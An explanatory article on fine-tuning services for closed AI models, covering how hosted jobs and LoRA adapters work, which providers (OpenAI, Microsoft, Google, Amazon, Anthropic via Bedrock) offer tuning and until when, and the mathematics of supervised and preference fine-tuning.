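# Fine-tuning and customization services for closed AI models

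## How a hosted fine-tuning job works

A fine-tuning service for a closed AI model lets a customer train a private version of the model without receiving a copy of it. The customer supplies examples of the behavior it wants. The provider, which is either the model's developer or a cloud company that hosts the developer's models, runs the training on its own machines and returns a name for the new version. The customer then sends requests to that name, much as it would to the ordinary model. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all run such services for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI was long the main provider but is now withdrawing. After 6 January 2027, even its existing customers cannot start new self-serve jobs (jobs that need no individual approval), although versions they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

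### Weights, and who has them

A language model consists of a great many numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the leading models of that year at more than a trillion. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over tens of trillions of tokens. The model's behavior comes from these weights rather than from written rules such as "answer politely", so a lasting change in behavior normally requires more training.

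Whoever has a model's weights can run it and train it further, so access to the weights matters most for fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights secret and lets others use the model only through its own service or a cloud partner's. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and run or train it within the terms of its licence. Developers can also publish the training data or the network's design, but commercial developers seldom publish everything because they want to keep some competitive edge, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A few research models, including Pythia and OLMo, come with their whole training pipeline.

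So a company with enough hardware can fine-tune Llama in its own building. It can fine-tune Gemini only if Google does the work.

### Prompts, documents and fine-tuning

Most customers should try something cheaper before fine-tuning. The simplest way to steer a model is with a prompt, which contains instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. The prompt must be sent with every request, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. With retrieval, software also looks up relevant documents, such as a shop's current returns policy, and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a small, chosen set of data, so that the new behavior persists without the instructions.

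Google Cloud advises customers to find the best prompt they can first, and to fine-tune only if errors keep recurring and they have about 100 or more labeled examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that fine-tuning helps because training can use more examples than fit into a prompt, and because later prompts can be shorter, which makes each request cheaper and faster.

Fine-tuning has proved a poor way to teach a model facts. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to train five models on recent news, invented people, revised medical guidelines and renamed pieces of code. After 30 passes through the data, OpenAI's models could recite the training answers almost perfectly, but they did much worse on reworked questions that required them to use those facts. When asked whether an invented person weighed more than 150 pounds,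 after training on that person's weight, the best model was right 45% of the time, up from 38% before training. Across all five models, accuracy on reworked questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updates to old ones, and the two Gemini models struggled even to memorize the training answers. Newer models may do better, but the result fits providers' advice to use fine-tuning for format, tone and narrow tasks. Retrieval suits facts that change, though Wu and colleagues point out that models do not reliably follow a supplied document when it contradicts their earlier training.

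### One job from start to finish

Take a company that wants to sort incoming support tickets into billing, login and shipping. Its staff have already sorted several hundred by hand, and those become the training data. The usual file format is JSONL, a text file in which every line is one complete record. Each record holds a short conversation that ends with the answer the model should learn to give:

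```json
{"messages": [{"role": "system", "content": "Sort the ticket: billing, login or shipping."}, {"role": "user", "content": "You took payment twice for one order."}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "billing"}]}
```

The "system" entry is the standing instruction, the "user" entry is the ticket and the "assistant" entry is the target output. Microsoft warns that the model may perform worse if the standing instruction in later use differs from the one in training.

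OpenAI and Microsoft both refuse a file with fewer than ten examples, but even ten is too few to do much. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, suggests starting with 50 carefully prepared examples and, if those make no difference, rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. Microsoft recommends 500 or more for a model in real use. A company that trains on its whole archive without pruning it may end up with a worse model than it expected. It should also keep some tickets out of the training file, because only a test on tickets the model has never seen can show whether it has learned to sort or has memorized the answers.

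The customer uploads the file and gets back a file identifier. It then names a starting model, which is the provider's finished model and which providers usually call the "base model", and picks a training method. Supervised fine-tuning, or training the model to reproduce example answers, is OpenAI's default. A few settings remain:

- **Epochs** are full passes through the training file.
- **Batch size** is the number of examples that go into each update of the weights. With 600 tickets, a batch size of 4 and three epochs, the provider makes 150 updates per pass and 450 in all.
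- **The learning-rate multiplier** scales how far each update moves the weights. Microsoft applies it to the rate from the model's original training and suggests trying values from 0.02 to 0.2. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a multiplier on Google's own recommended rate, with a default of 1, so the same number can mean different things at the two companies.

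A customer can leave all of these settings at their defaults, and Google recommends doing so on the first attempt. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* suggests training for one or two fewer epochs if the model's answers are less varied than expected, and raising the learning rate multiplier if the model does not seem to be converging.

Next the provider checks the file. Microsoft's automatic checks cover the format, the text encoding and the size, which must stay under 512 megabytes. Providers may also screen the content. The job then waits in a queue and runs for minutes to hours. In the sample record in OpenAI's guide, a small ten-epoch job on GPT-4.1 nano finished about 15 minutes after it was created.

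While the job runs, the customer can watch two metrics, loss and token accuracy. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the example answers and should fall. Token accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly and should rise. If the customer supplies a validation file, the provider also computes both metrics on examples outside the training set. Good training metrics and worsening validation metrics indicate overfitting, where the model memorizes its examples and loses the general pattern.

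Providers save checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model from the end of each epoch. OpenAI and Microsoft keep the last three, so a customer can go back to an earlier one if the final epoch made the model worse. Microsoft also runs safety evaluations before it lets a customer deploy a checkpoint from a paused job.

When the job finishes, the customer receives a model name. OpenAI's sample job produced `ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH`, which encodes the starting model, the organization and a random identifier. On Google's service the tuned model also gets its own endpoint, an address on Google's servers to which the customer's software sends requests. Each checkpoint gets one too, unless the customer asks for only the last checkpoint. Microsoft adds a deployment step and charges for hosting by the hour. It deletes any deployment that sits idle for more than 15 days but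 keeps the model, so the customer can deploy it again. The customer then runs its reserved tickets through the starting model and the fine-tuned one and compares the results. It can also use the fine-tuned model as the starting model for another job.

### Adapters, or how one model serves many customers

Fine-tuning every weight of a trillion-weight model for a customer would leave the provider with another trillion weights to store and run. Most of the industry avoids this by training adapters, small sets of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, introduced the leading version, low-rank adaptation.

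A language model does much of its computation by multiplying by large matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Full fine-tuning would change every weight in such a matrix, W. LoRA freezes W, trains two thin matrices A and B, and uses W + BA in place of W. If the input to W is a list of 4,096 numbers, A might reduce it to 16 numbers, which B expands back to 4,096. The model adds the result to W's output. The 16 is the rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so BA is also zero at the first step and the model behaves exactly like the starting model.

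The saving is easy to work out. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 weights. By the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), an adapter has as many numbers as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two sides:

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

That is 1/128 of the original number, or about 0.8%. Training also takes less computation because the computer doesn't have to work out an update for every entry of W. Thinking Machines calculates that each pass takes slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

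In experiments on open-weight Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched the quality of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. A few hundred support tickets are far below that limit. LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapters covered all the main layers of the network. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done, made learning slower.

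For a provider, the larger gain comes after training, when it can load the big model once and keep a small adapter for each customer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total storage as the size of the shared model plus the number of customers times the size of one adapter. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues calculate that one hundred separately trained copies would take about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters takes about 354 gigabytes.

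Customers can also share a model when it answers requests. A provider could add BA into W permanently, which doesn't slow the model down, but that copy would then serve only one customer's version. The newer approach, which *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes, keeps BA and W separate. The machine gathers requests from many customers into one batch, does the computationally heavy multiplication by W for all of them together, and then adds each customer's own small correction. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes a similar arrangement as of July 2023. Google stored each adapter in storage reserved for that customer and sent it with the customer's request to a shared, frozen model, which used it for that one answer and did not retain it.

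Providers differ in how much of this they disclose. Microsoft says it uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), including for the OpenAI models it hosts. Google lets customers choose an "adapter size" for supervised tuning and names LoRA in its description of reinforcement fine-tuning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers. OpenAI's guide says only that training updates the model's weights, and in 2024 Wu and colleagues found no statement about whether the company used LoRA. It probably did, judging by Microsoft's practice with the same models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said that its service for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku trains a separate, private copy of the starting model for each customer. This could be full fine-tuning or an adapter on a dedicated copy, and customers cannot tell which.

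### Safety training and refusals

The starting model has already had safety training, in which the developer trains it to behave acceptably and refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model toward the kind they prefer. Providers may also run separate filters on inputs and outputs, but the model's own refusals come from the same weights it uses to sort tickets and write emails. A customer's fine-tuning changes the effect of those weights, so it can change how readily the model refuses, even if the training file doesn't mention anything dangerous.

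### Who controls what

| The customer holds | The provider holds |
|---|---|
| The training examples and the reserved test set | The weights of the starting model and of any adapter |
| The choice of starting model, method and a few settings | The training algorithm and the limits on the settings |
| A model name, and the ability to send requests to it | The machines, the checks and the off switch |

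The customer may own the fine-tuned model under the contract, but in practice only has access to it. An adapter is of little use without the exact model it was trained on, and the provider keeps that model.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every model fine-tuned from them. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano, the model in OpenAI's sample job. A company that sorts its tickets with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini will still have its file of examples on 15 January, but OpenAI's self-serve platform will have been closed to new training jobs for nine days. The company will have to take the file to another provider, train an open-weight model, or go back to writing prompts.

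## Which companies have offered fine-tuning of closed models, and to whom

OpenAI was the first of these companies to let customers fine-tune its models, and it has set a date for ending the service. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure and sets its own schedule for them. Anthropic let customers fine-tune one small model through Amazon, but that model is no longer available. Google and Amazon still accept new fine-tuning jobs, mostly on their smaller models.

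### OpenAI, 2021 to 2025

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to fine-tuning in December 2021. Customers could fine-tune four sizes, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, all trained only to predict text. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for the versions it had trained to follow instructions, so a customer who wanted a polite assistant had to supply examples of polite responses.

In August 2023, OpenAI added GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to its fine-tuning service. Customers could now start from a model that already held a conversation and refused harmful requests, and they needed fewer examples to get usable results, though their fine-tuning could also erode those refusals.

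Customers have repeatedly risked losing their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the models they started from. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models, along with every version that customers had trained from them. OpenAI supplied two replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, then closed those to new training on 28 October 2024, according to one customer's list in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The customer knew of no end date for models already trained from the replacements and guessed that they would last until five years after the starting model's own shutdown. That guess was optimistic, because OpenAI's rule for the models it is now retiring is that fine-tuned versions stop on the same schedule as their starting models.

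OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected developers. In November 2023 it announced an experimental program and invited developers who were already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply. It dropped this restriction for its newer models the next summer, when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4o in August to developers on paid plans. From then until GPT-5 came out a year later, even a small firm could train a private version of OpenAI's main general-purpose model.

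In December 2024 OpenAI also added preference fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair. That month it began offering reinforcement fine-tuning to selected applicants. In May 2025 it released reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, a small model that works through a problem before answering, to organizations that had verified their identity. A few days later Microsoft said it would offer the same method for o4-mini on Azure, along with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano (*Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry*, 2025).

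OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in a private beta but did not open any member of the GPT-5 family to self-serve training. As OpenAI began retiring older models, it advised customers of GPT-4.1 nano to move to GPT-5 nano, which they could not tune. One customer complained that GPT-5 nano would not classify their texts correctly without tuning.

### OpenAI closes the service

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

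Under the July rule, eligibility depended on recent use, regardless of past spending. The rule's 60-day window began on 3 May, four days before the announcement. As the rule was worded, a company with an idle fine-tuned model could therefore have stayed eligible by sending that model a single request in May or June. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether the 60-day test still applies after 2 July, so a customer that wants one last training run would be wise to keep using its current model.

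OpenAI's email to customers, quoted by one of them in another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, allows training jobs "through" 6 January, but according to OpenAI's documentation customers lose access "on" that date. It is therefore safer to start jobs by the 5th. The same customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Academic researchers who used the service for safety experiments are losing it on the same schedule as everyone else.

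Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working when OpenAI shuts down the base models on 14 January 2027. New fine-tuning jobs end eight days earlier, so a GPT-4.1 model trained on the last possible day can be used for about a week. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster exit. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through its sales team.

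OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers who switch get a much newer model but lose their fine-tuning. The newer model may do the task better with only a prompt, but each customer has to test that on its own examples. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for such tests, to close on 30 November and directs customers to a separate product, Promptfoo.

Of two other tunable models, GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down on 23 October, and o4-mini is not on OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns as of 18 November. This means o4-mini has either been shut down already or has no announced shutdown date.

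### Microsoft keeps the same models longer

Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models on Azure, and it has been more generous than OpenAI with fine-tuned versions. In 2025 it promised extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, acknowledging that not every customer could retrain and test a replacement in the few months before the GPT-4o series retired.

In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Azure, according to an employee's post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Existing customers can keep training both models until at least the end of September (the post gives the date as 31 September), as can new customers who signed up by 31 March 2026. Deployments, the running copies that answer requests, last until 31 March 2027. A company can therefore use a fine-tuned GPT-4o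 on Azure for 11 weeks longer than at OpenAI.

According to the post, Microsoft would also be the only provider to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April. If so, customers still training at OpenAI are using the GPT-4.1 models. The September date was only a minimum, so customers who want to retrain GPT-4o on Azure now need to check whether Microsoft still allows it.

For the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, Microsoft ends training when it retires the starting model from Azure, and ends deployments of fine-tuned versions a year later. This is the most useful promise any of these providers has made to customers who use a tuned model daily, because it gives them a year to build a replacement while the old model still works. On 21 May 2026, Microsoft listed the three GPT-4.1 models for both supervised and preference fine-tuning, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. It also offered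 supervised fine-tuning in preview for four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, though customers could train these equally well elsewhere.

Microsoft is also the only provider that sells fine-tuning of GPT-5. On 21 May its list still showed reinforcement fine-tuning of the model in private preview, but by the end of the month Microsoft (2026) had moved it to what it calls gated general availability. The service now has the uptime commitments of a finished product, but Microsoft must approve each customer before they can use it.

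It is unclear how long Microsoft will offer tuning of GPT-5. The version it tunes is dated 7 August 2025, and OpenAI shuts down that version on its own service on 11 December 2026. Microsoft's date for Azure may differ, and customers have had trouble finding it. In March 2026 one of them, Lu (2026), wrote on Microsoft's question forum that the documentation gave 15 April 2026 as the retirement date while the deployment portal showed something else. A Microsoft moderator answered that GPT-5 and GPT-5 chat were separate models and that the portal normally had the latest date.

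Microsoft has also stated that fine-tuned models retire on a different schedule from their base models. If it treats GPT-5 as it treats GPT-4.1, approved customers could use their fine-tuned versions for a year after GPT-5 leaves Azure, but could not train new ones. This is a guess, because Microsoft's February table of dates did not cover GPT-5. A customer applying for access now should ask for the retirement dates of both GPT-5 and its fine-tuned versions in writing.

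### Anthropic opened one model, through Amazon

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family, was the only model Anthropic offered for self-serve fine-tuning. Customers had to train it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many developers, rather than on Anthropic's own platform. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability on 1 November 2024 in one AWS region, US West (Oregon), and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

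The service accepted new fine-tuning jobs for 16 months. On 10 March 2026, Amazon moved Claude 3 Haiku in that region to Legacy status, its term for a model with a scheduled end date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers can't start fine-tuning jobs on a Legacy model but can keep using versions they have already trained. Amazon ended the model in that region on 10 September. It kept the untuned Claude 3 Haiku running in a few other regions into November, but customers could not fine-tune it there.

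Providers' lists of tunable models can lag months behind these changes. On 30 July 2026, the table in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as tunable in Oregon, more than four months after Amazon's rule had stopped new jobs. It also listed four Llama 3.2 models that Amazon had withdrawn from that region on 7 July. Anyone choosing a model to tune on Bedrock should also check its lifecycle status.

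No other Claude model was in that table. Google's cloud also sells access to Claude, including Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the tuning launches Google announced between August and late November 2026 involved a Claude model. So as of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no self-serve way to fine-tune any Claude model.

### Google tunes its smaller Gemini models

Google offers fine-tuning of Gemini only through its cloud platform, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI.

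In spring 2026, some Google customers faced the shutdown of older models before they could tune the new ones. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's forum, a customer running fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product noted that Google had scheduled that model to shut down on 17 June, while no Gemini 3 model was open to supervised tuning. In *Allowlist request*, another customer, which was building a real-time interview product and had got as far as it could with prompts, asked Google to let its project tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It could select only the 2.5 models for tuning, and it understood that Google was admitting customers to 3.1 one by one.

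Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash on 19 October, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. Customers can train on Google's US or European endpoints and, since November, can also serve the tuned models worldwide. Google also sells reserved capacity for companies that need their tuned models to stay fast at busy times.

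Customers have a fairly short time to use a tunable model here as well. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and made tuning generally available five months later. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the model's retirement date as 19 May 2027 or later, so a customer who began tuning in October could count on seven months of use. Tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash came sooner, about 11 weeks after the model's general release.

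All four of these models belong to Google's Flash line of faster, cheaper models. In October and November Google released four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but by 23 November it had not announced fine-tuning for any of them. Most of the alternatives available to Google's customers had no announced fine-tuning either, and by late 2026 customers could only prompt the strongest model from any of these companies.

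Google offers other methods, but on fewer models or to fewer people. It opened preference tuning to users of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, according to its forum post *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, and Google Cloud still listed the method on 24 November 2026. As of 15 June, reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with training in one US region and through a beta version of the programming interface, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. On 15 September Google added a preview version to its web console, where customers can test their scoring rules on sample prompts before they pay for a job. Google also began early access on 8 May to a distillation service, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

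### Amazon withdraws some Nova models and keeps the tunable ones

In July 2025, Amazon opened customization of three of its own Nova models, Micro, Lite and Pro, to customers of SageMaker AI, its platform for machine-learning engineers. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) lists an unusually wide choice of methods. Besides supervised and preference training, customers could distill a model or continue its original training on more raw text, and they could update all of its weights instead of only training an adapter. Bedrock, the simpler route, supported supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning and distillation as of April 2026, according to AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026).

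Business Insider reported on 28 July 2026 that Amazon was cutting back its work on Nova to concentrate on one new flagship model. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) named four models that had lost priority: Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Staff said these were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning Amazon supports existing customers but does little further development.

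So far, the change has affected fine-tuning customers less than the headline suggests. Of those four, only Canvas was on Amazon's list of tunable models. Amazon ended Nova Sonic, an older speech model, on 14 September, and Canvas and Reel on 30 September. On 4 November, its lists of Legacy and ended models did not include Nova Micro, Lite, Pro or 2 Lite, the four text models that customers can train on Bedrock.

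Amazon's July table also listed seven Llama models, but Amazon had already ended four of them by then, and it moved the other three to Legacy status on 30 September. The Nova models are now the only language models from the table that still accept new jobs.

eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) names Nova 2 Lite, but not Micro, Lite or Pro, among the models that Amazon reportedly continues to develop. Amazon is also reportedly continuing Nova Forge, its program for customers who want a more deeply customized model. eWEEK also reports that Amazon's job cuts reached staff who worked on model customization. A customer starting today would have better reason to pick Nova 2 Lite than the three older models.

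Amazon ends training on a model at the start of its notice period, when the model enters Legacy status. After that, a customer cannot retrain the model even to correct a mistake in the training examples, and may lose access after 15 days without use. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives a Legacy period of six months for most models and 45 days for some. Forty-five days is very little time to prepare data, train a replacement, test it and move a live product over, so a customer should look up the period before training anything.

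### Who can start a fine-tuning job, as of 5 December 2026

The date under each provider's name is the date of its most recent published information. "Any customer" means that the provider requires a paying account but not individual approval.

| Provider | Models | Methods | Who may start a new job | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (18 November 2026) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Existing customers that passed the 60-day test | New jobs end 6 January 2027; fine-tuned models stop 14 January 2027 |
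| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised, preference | Any customer | Training ends when Microsoft retires the starting model; fine-tuned models run one more year |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | o4-mini | Reinforcement | Any customer | Same rule as GPT-4.1 |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Supervised; preference for GPT-4o only | Customers who were tuning them by 31 March 2026, if training is still open | Training promised only to the end of September 2026; fine-tuned models stop 31 March 2027 |
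| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers that Microsoft has approved | Unclear; OpenAI shuts down its own GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon (4 November 2026) | None; formerly Claude 3 Haiku | Formerly supervised | Nobody | New jobs ended 10 March 2026; the model ended 10 September 2026 in its tuning region |
| Google (20 November 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.8 Flash | Supervised | Any customer | Gemini 3.5 Flash retires 19 May 2027 or later |
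| Google (15 September 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Reinforcement, in preview | Any customer, with training in one US region as of June | As above |
| Amazon (4 November 2026) | Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and 2 Lite | Supervised, reinforcement and distillation, varying by model | Any customer, in the US East (N. Virginia) region | None announced |

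## Training on examples, preferences and a larger model's answers

Every provider that has let customers fine-tune a closed model has offered supervised fine-tuning, and Microsoft tells most customers to start with it. Preference fine-tuning usually comes second, as a refinement. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider runs the customer's prompt and example answer through the model and notes the probability the model gave to each token of the answer. The loss for that example is the sum of the minus logarithms of those probabilities:

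loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(token n)

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02. A model that was certain of every token in the answer would have a loss of zero. The provider adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

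Only the assistant's messages count toward the loss, and OpenAI lets customers exclude some of those too. In OpenAI's example training record, a sarcastic chatbot called Marv first answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, then gives a sarcastic version when the user asks for one. The customer gives the plain answer a weight of 0 and the sarcastic one a weight of 1, so the model trains only on the sarcastic answer.

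The loss measures only how closely the model reproduces the example answers, so the model also learns their faults. OpenAI warns that if 60% of the examples decline to answer but only 5% of real requests call for that, the model will decline far too often. If the assistant in an example compliments a user on something the user never mentioned, the model may learn to make things up. If the people who wrote the examples agreed with each other on only 70% of them, the model probably can't do much better than 70%.

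More examples help once the existing ones are clean. OpenAI expects roughly the same improvement from each doubling of the data, so customers can train once on half of their examples and once on all of them, then use the difference in performance as a rough estimate of the gain from the next doubling. OpenAI also advises including the full instructions that worked best before fine-tuning in every example, especially with fewer than 100 examples. With shorter instructions, the model has to learn the task from the examples alone and may need more of them.

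A model can also reach a low loss by memorizing. In tests of commercial services, Wu and colleagues trained models on the fact that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When they asked about the same day in 2030, the model still answered 103. OpenAI's three models gave acceptable answers to between 4% and 10% of questions with altered dates. A held-out file would catch this only if it contained such questions, so customers should include both questions like the training examples and similar questions that need different answers.

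Accuracy on held-out questions is also a better guide to when to stop training than accuracy on the training file. In Wu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models had memorized the training answers after 10 to 20 epochs, but their accuracy on reworded questions was still rising at 30. OpenAI suggests adding one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training examples closely enough, which happens most often on tasks with a single right answer, such as sorting or extracting data.

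### Preference fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs good example answers for the model to copy. For qualities like politeness, it is often easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. The older way to use these choices was to train a second model to predict them, then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the second model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss function. OpenAI and Microsoft offer this method, known as DPO, for training on preferences.

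Each training record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* limits the records to text and to conversations of one turn. For each answer the provider works out a gain, which is the log-probability of the answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for the pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

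Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting.

The formula follows from the goal of the older method, which was to give high-scoring answers without moving far from the starting model. The model that best meets this goal takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives:

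score = β × gain + a term that depends only on the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B). Both answers have the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, which avoids a sum over every possible answer. This leaves the probability of the choice the person made, and the loss is minus its logarithm.

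Before training, the model is identical to the frozen copy, so for any pair both gains are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then gives one pair's preferred answer a gain of +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and its rejected answer a gain of −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The difference is 5, which a β of 0.1 scales to 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the loss falls to 0.474.

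The pair also changes the weights less as the model learns it. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's effect is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378 in this example. When they removed this scaling, the model could degenerate.

With β at 2 and the same gains, the loss would be about 0.00005, and the pair would have almost no influence left. A high β therefore keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, and a low one lets it move further. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and chooses one by default. The advice on picking a value by hand is inconsistent, so customers who don't want the default will have to try several. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) calls a value of about 1 a sensible starting point and then uses 0.1 in its example, while Microsoft gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5.

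The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains. Gains of −1 and −6 also give 0.474, although the preferred answer has become less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to other answers that nobody has compared. Training on the preferred answers first reduces this risk. OpenAI suggests this step, and Microsoft suggests it for some datasets. Rafailov and colleagues recommend it when the pairs did not come from the starting model, so that the comparison begins from a model that might plausibly have written the answers.

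Preference data suits tasks with many acceptable answers, some better than others. OpenAI gives the examples of summaries that need the right focus and chat messages that need the right tone. It advises against using the method to teach a completely new task, or where people have no clear preference. The company that sorts support tickets doesn't need it for sorting, since each ticket has one right label, but might use it for the replies it sends afterwards. OpenAI says more data is generally better, and suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs. It also says the choices should be consistent, so that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

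Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the older method at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a conversation. They tested models of up to 6 billion weights, which are small compared with the models that providers tune. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback that people did not work out the data and settings needed for good results until about the fall of 2023, some months after the paper.

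Fine-tuning produced a modest gain in OpenAI's demonstration. OpenAI built 500 pairs for a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants its support assistant to sound energetic and very friendly. It trained GPT-4.1 mini on 400 of them for two epochs, used 50 for validation and tested on the other 50. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies for friendliness from 0 to 4. The starting model averaged 2.525, and the fine-tuned model averaged 0.45 higher.

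But GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the friendly answers in the training data, after a one-sentence instruction to be "outrageously friendly". OpenAI tested the starting model without that instruction. A customer with the same problem might have done as well or better by putting the instruction in the prompt.

### Distillation

Distillation helps when a large model does a task well and a small one doesn't. The ticket company, for example, might have no hand-sorted tickets. It could write a careful prompt for GPT-4.1, have that model sort a few hundred tickets, discard the ones it got wrong, and train GPT-4.1 mini on the rest with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

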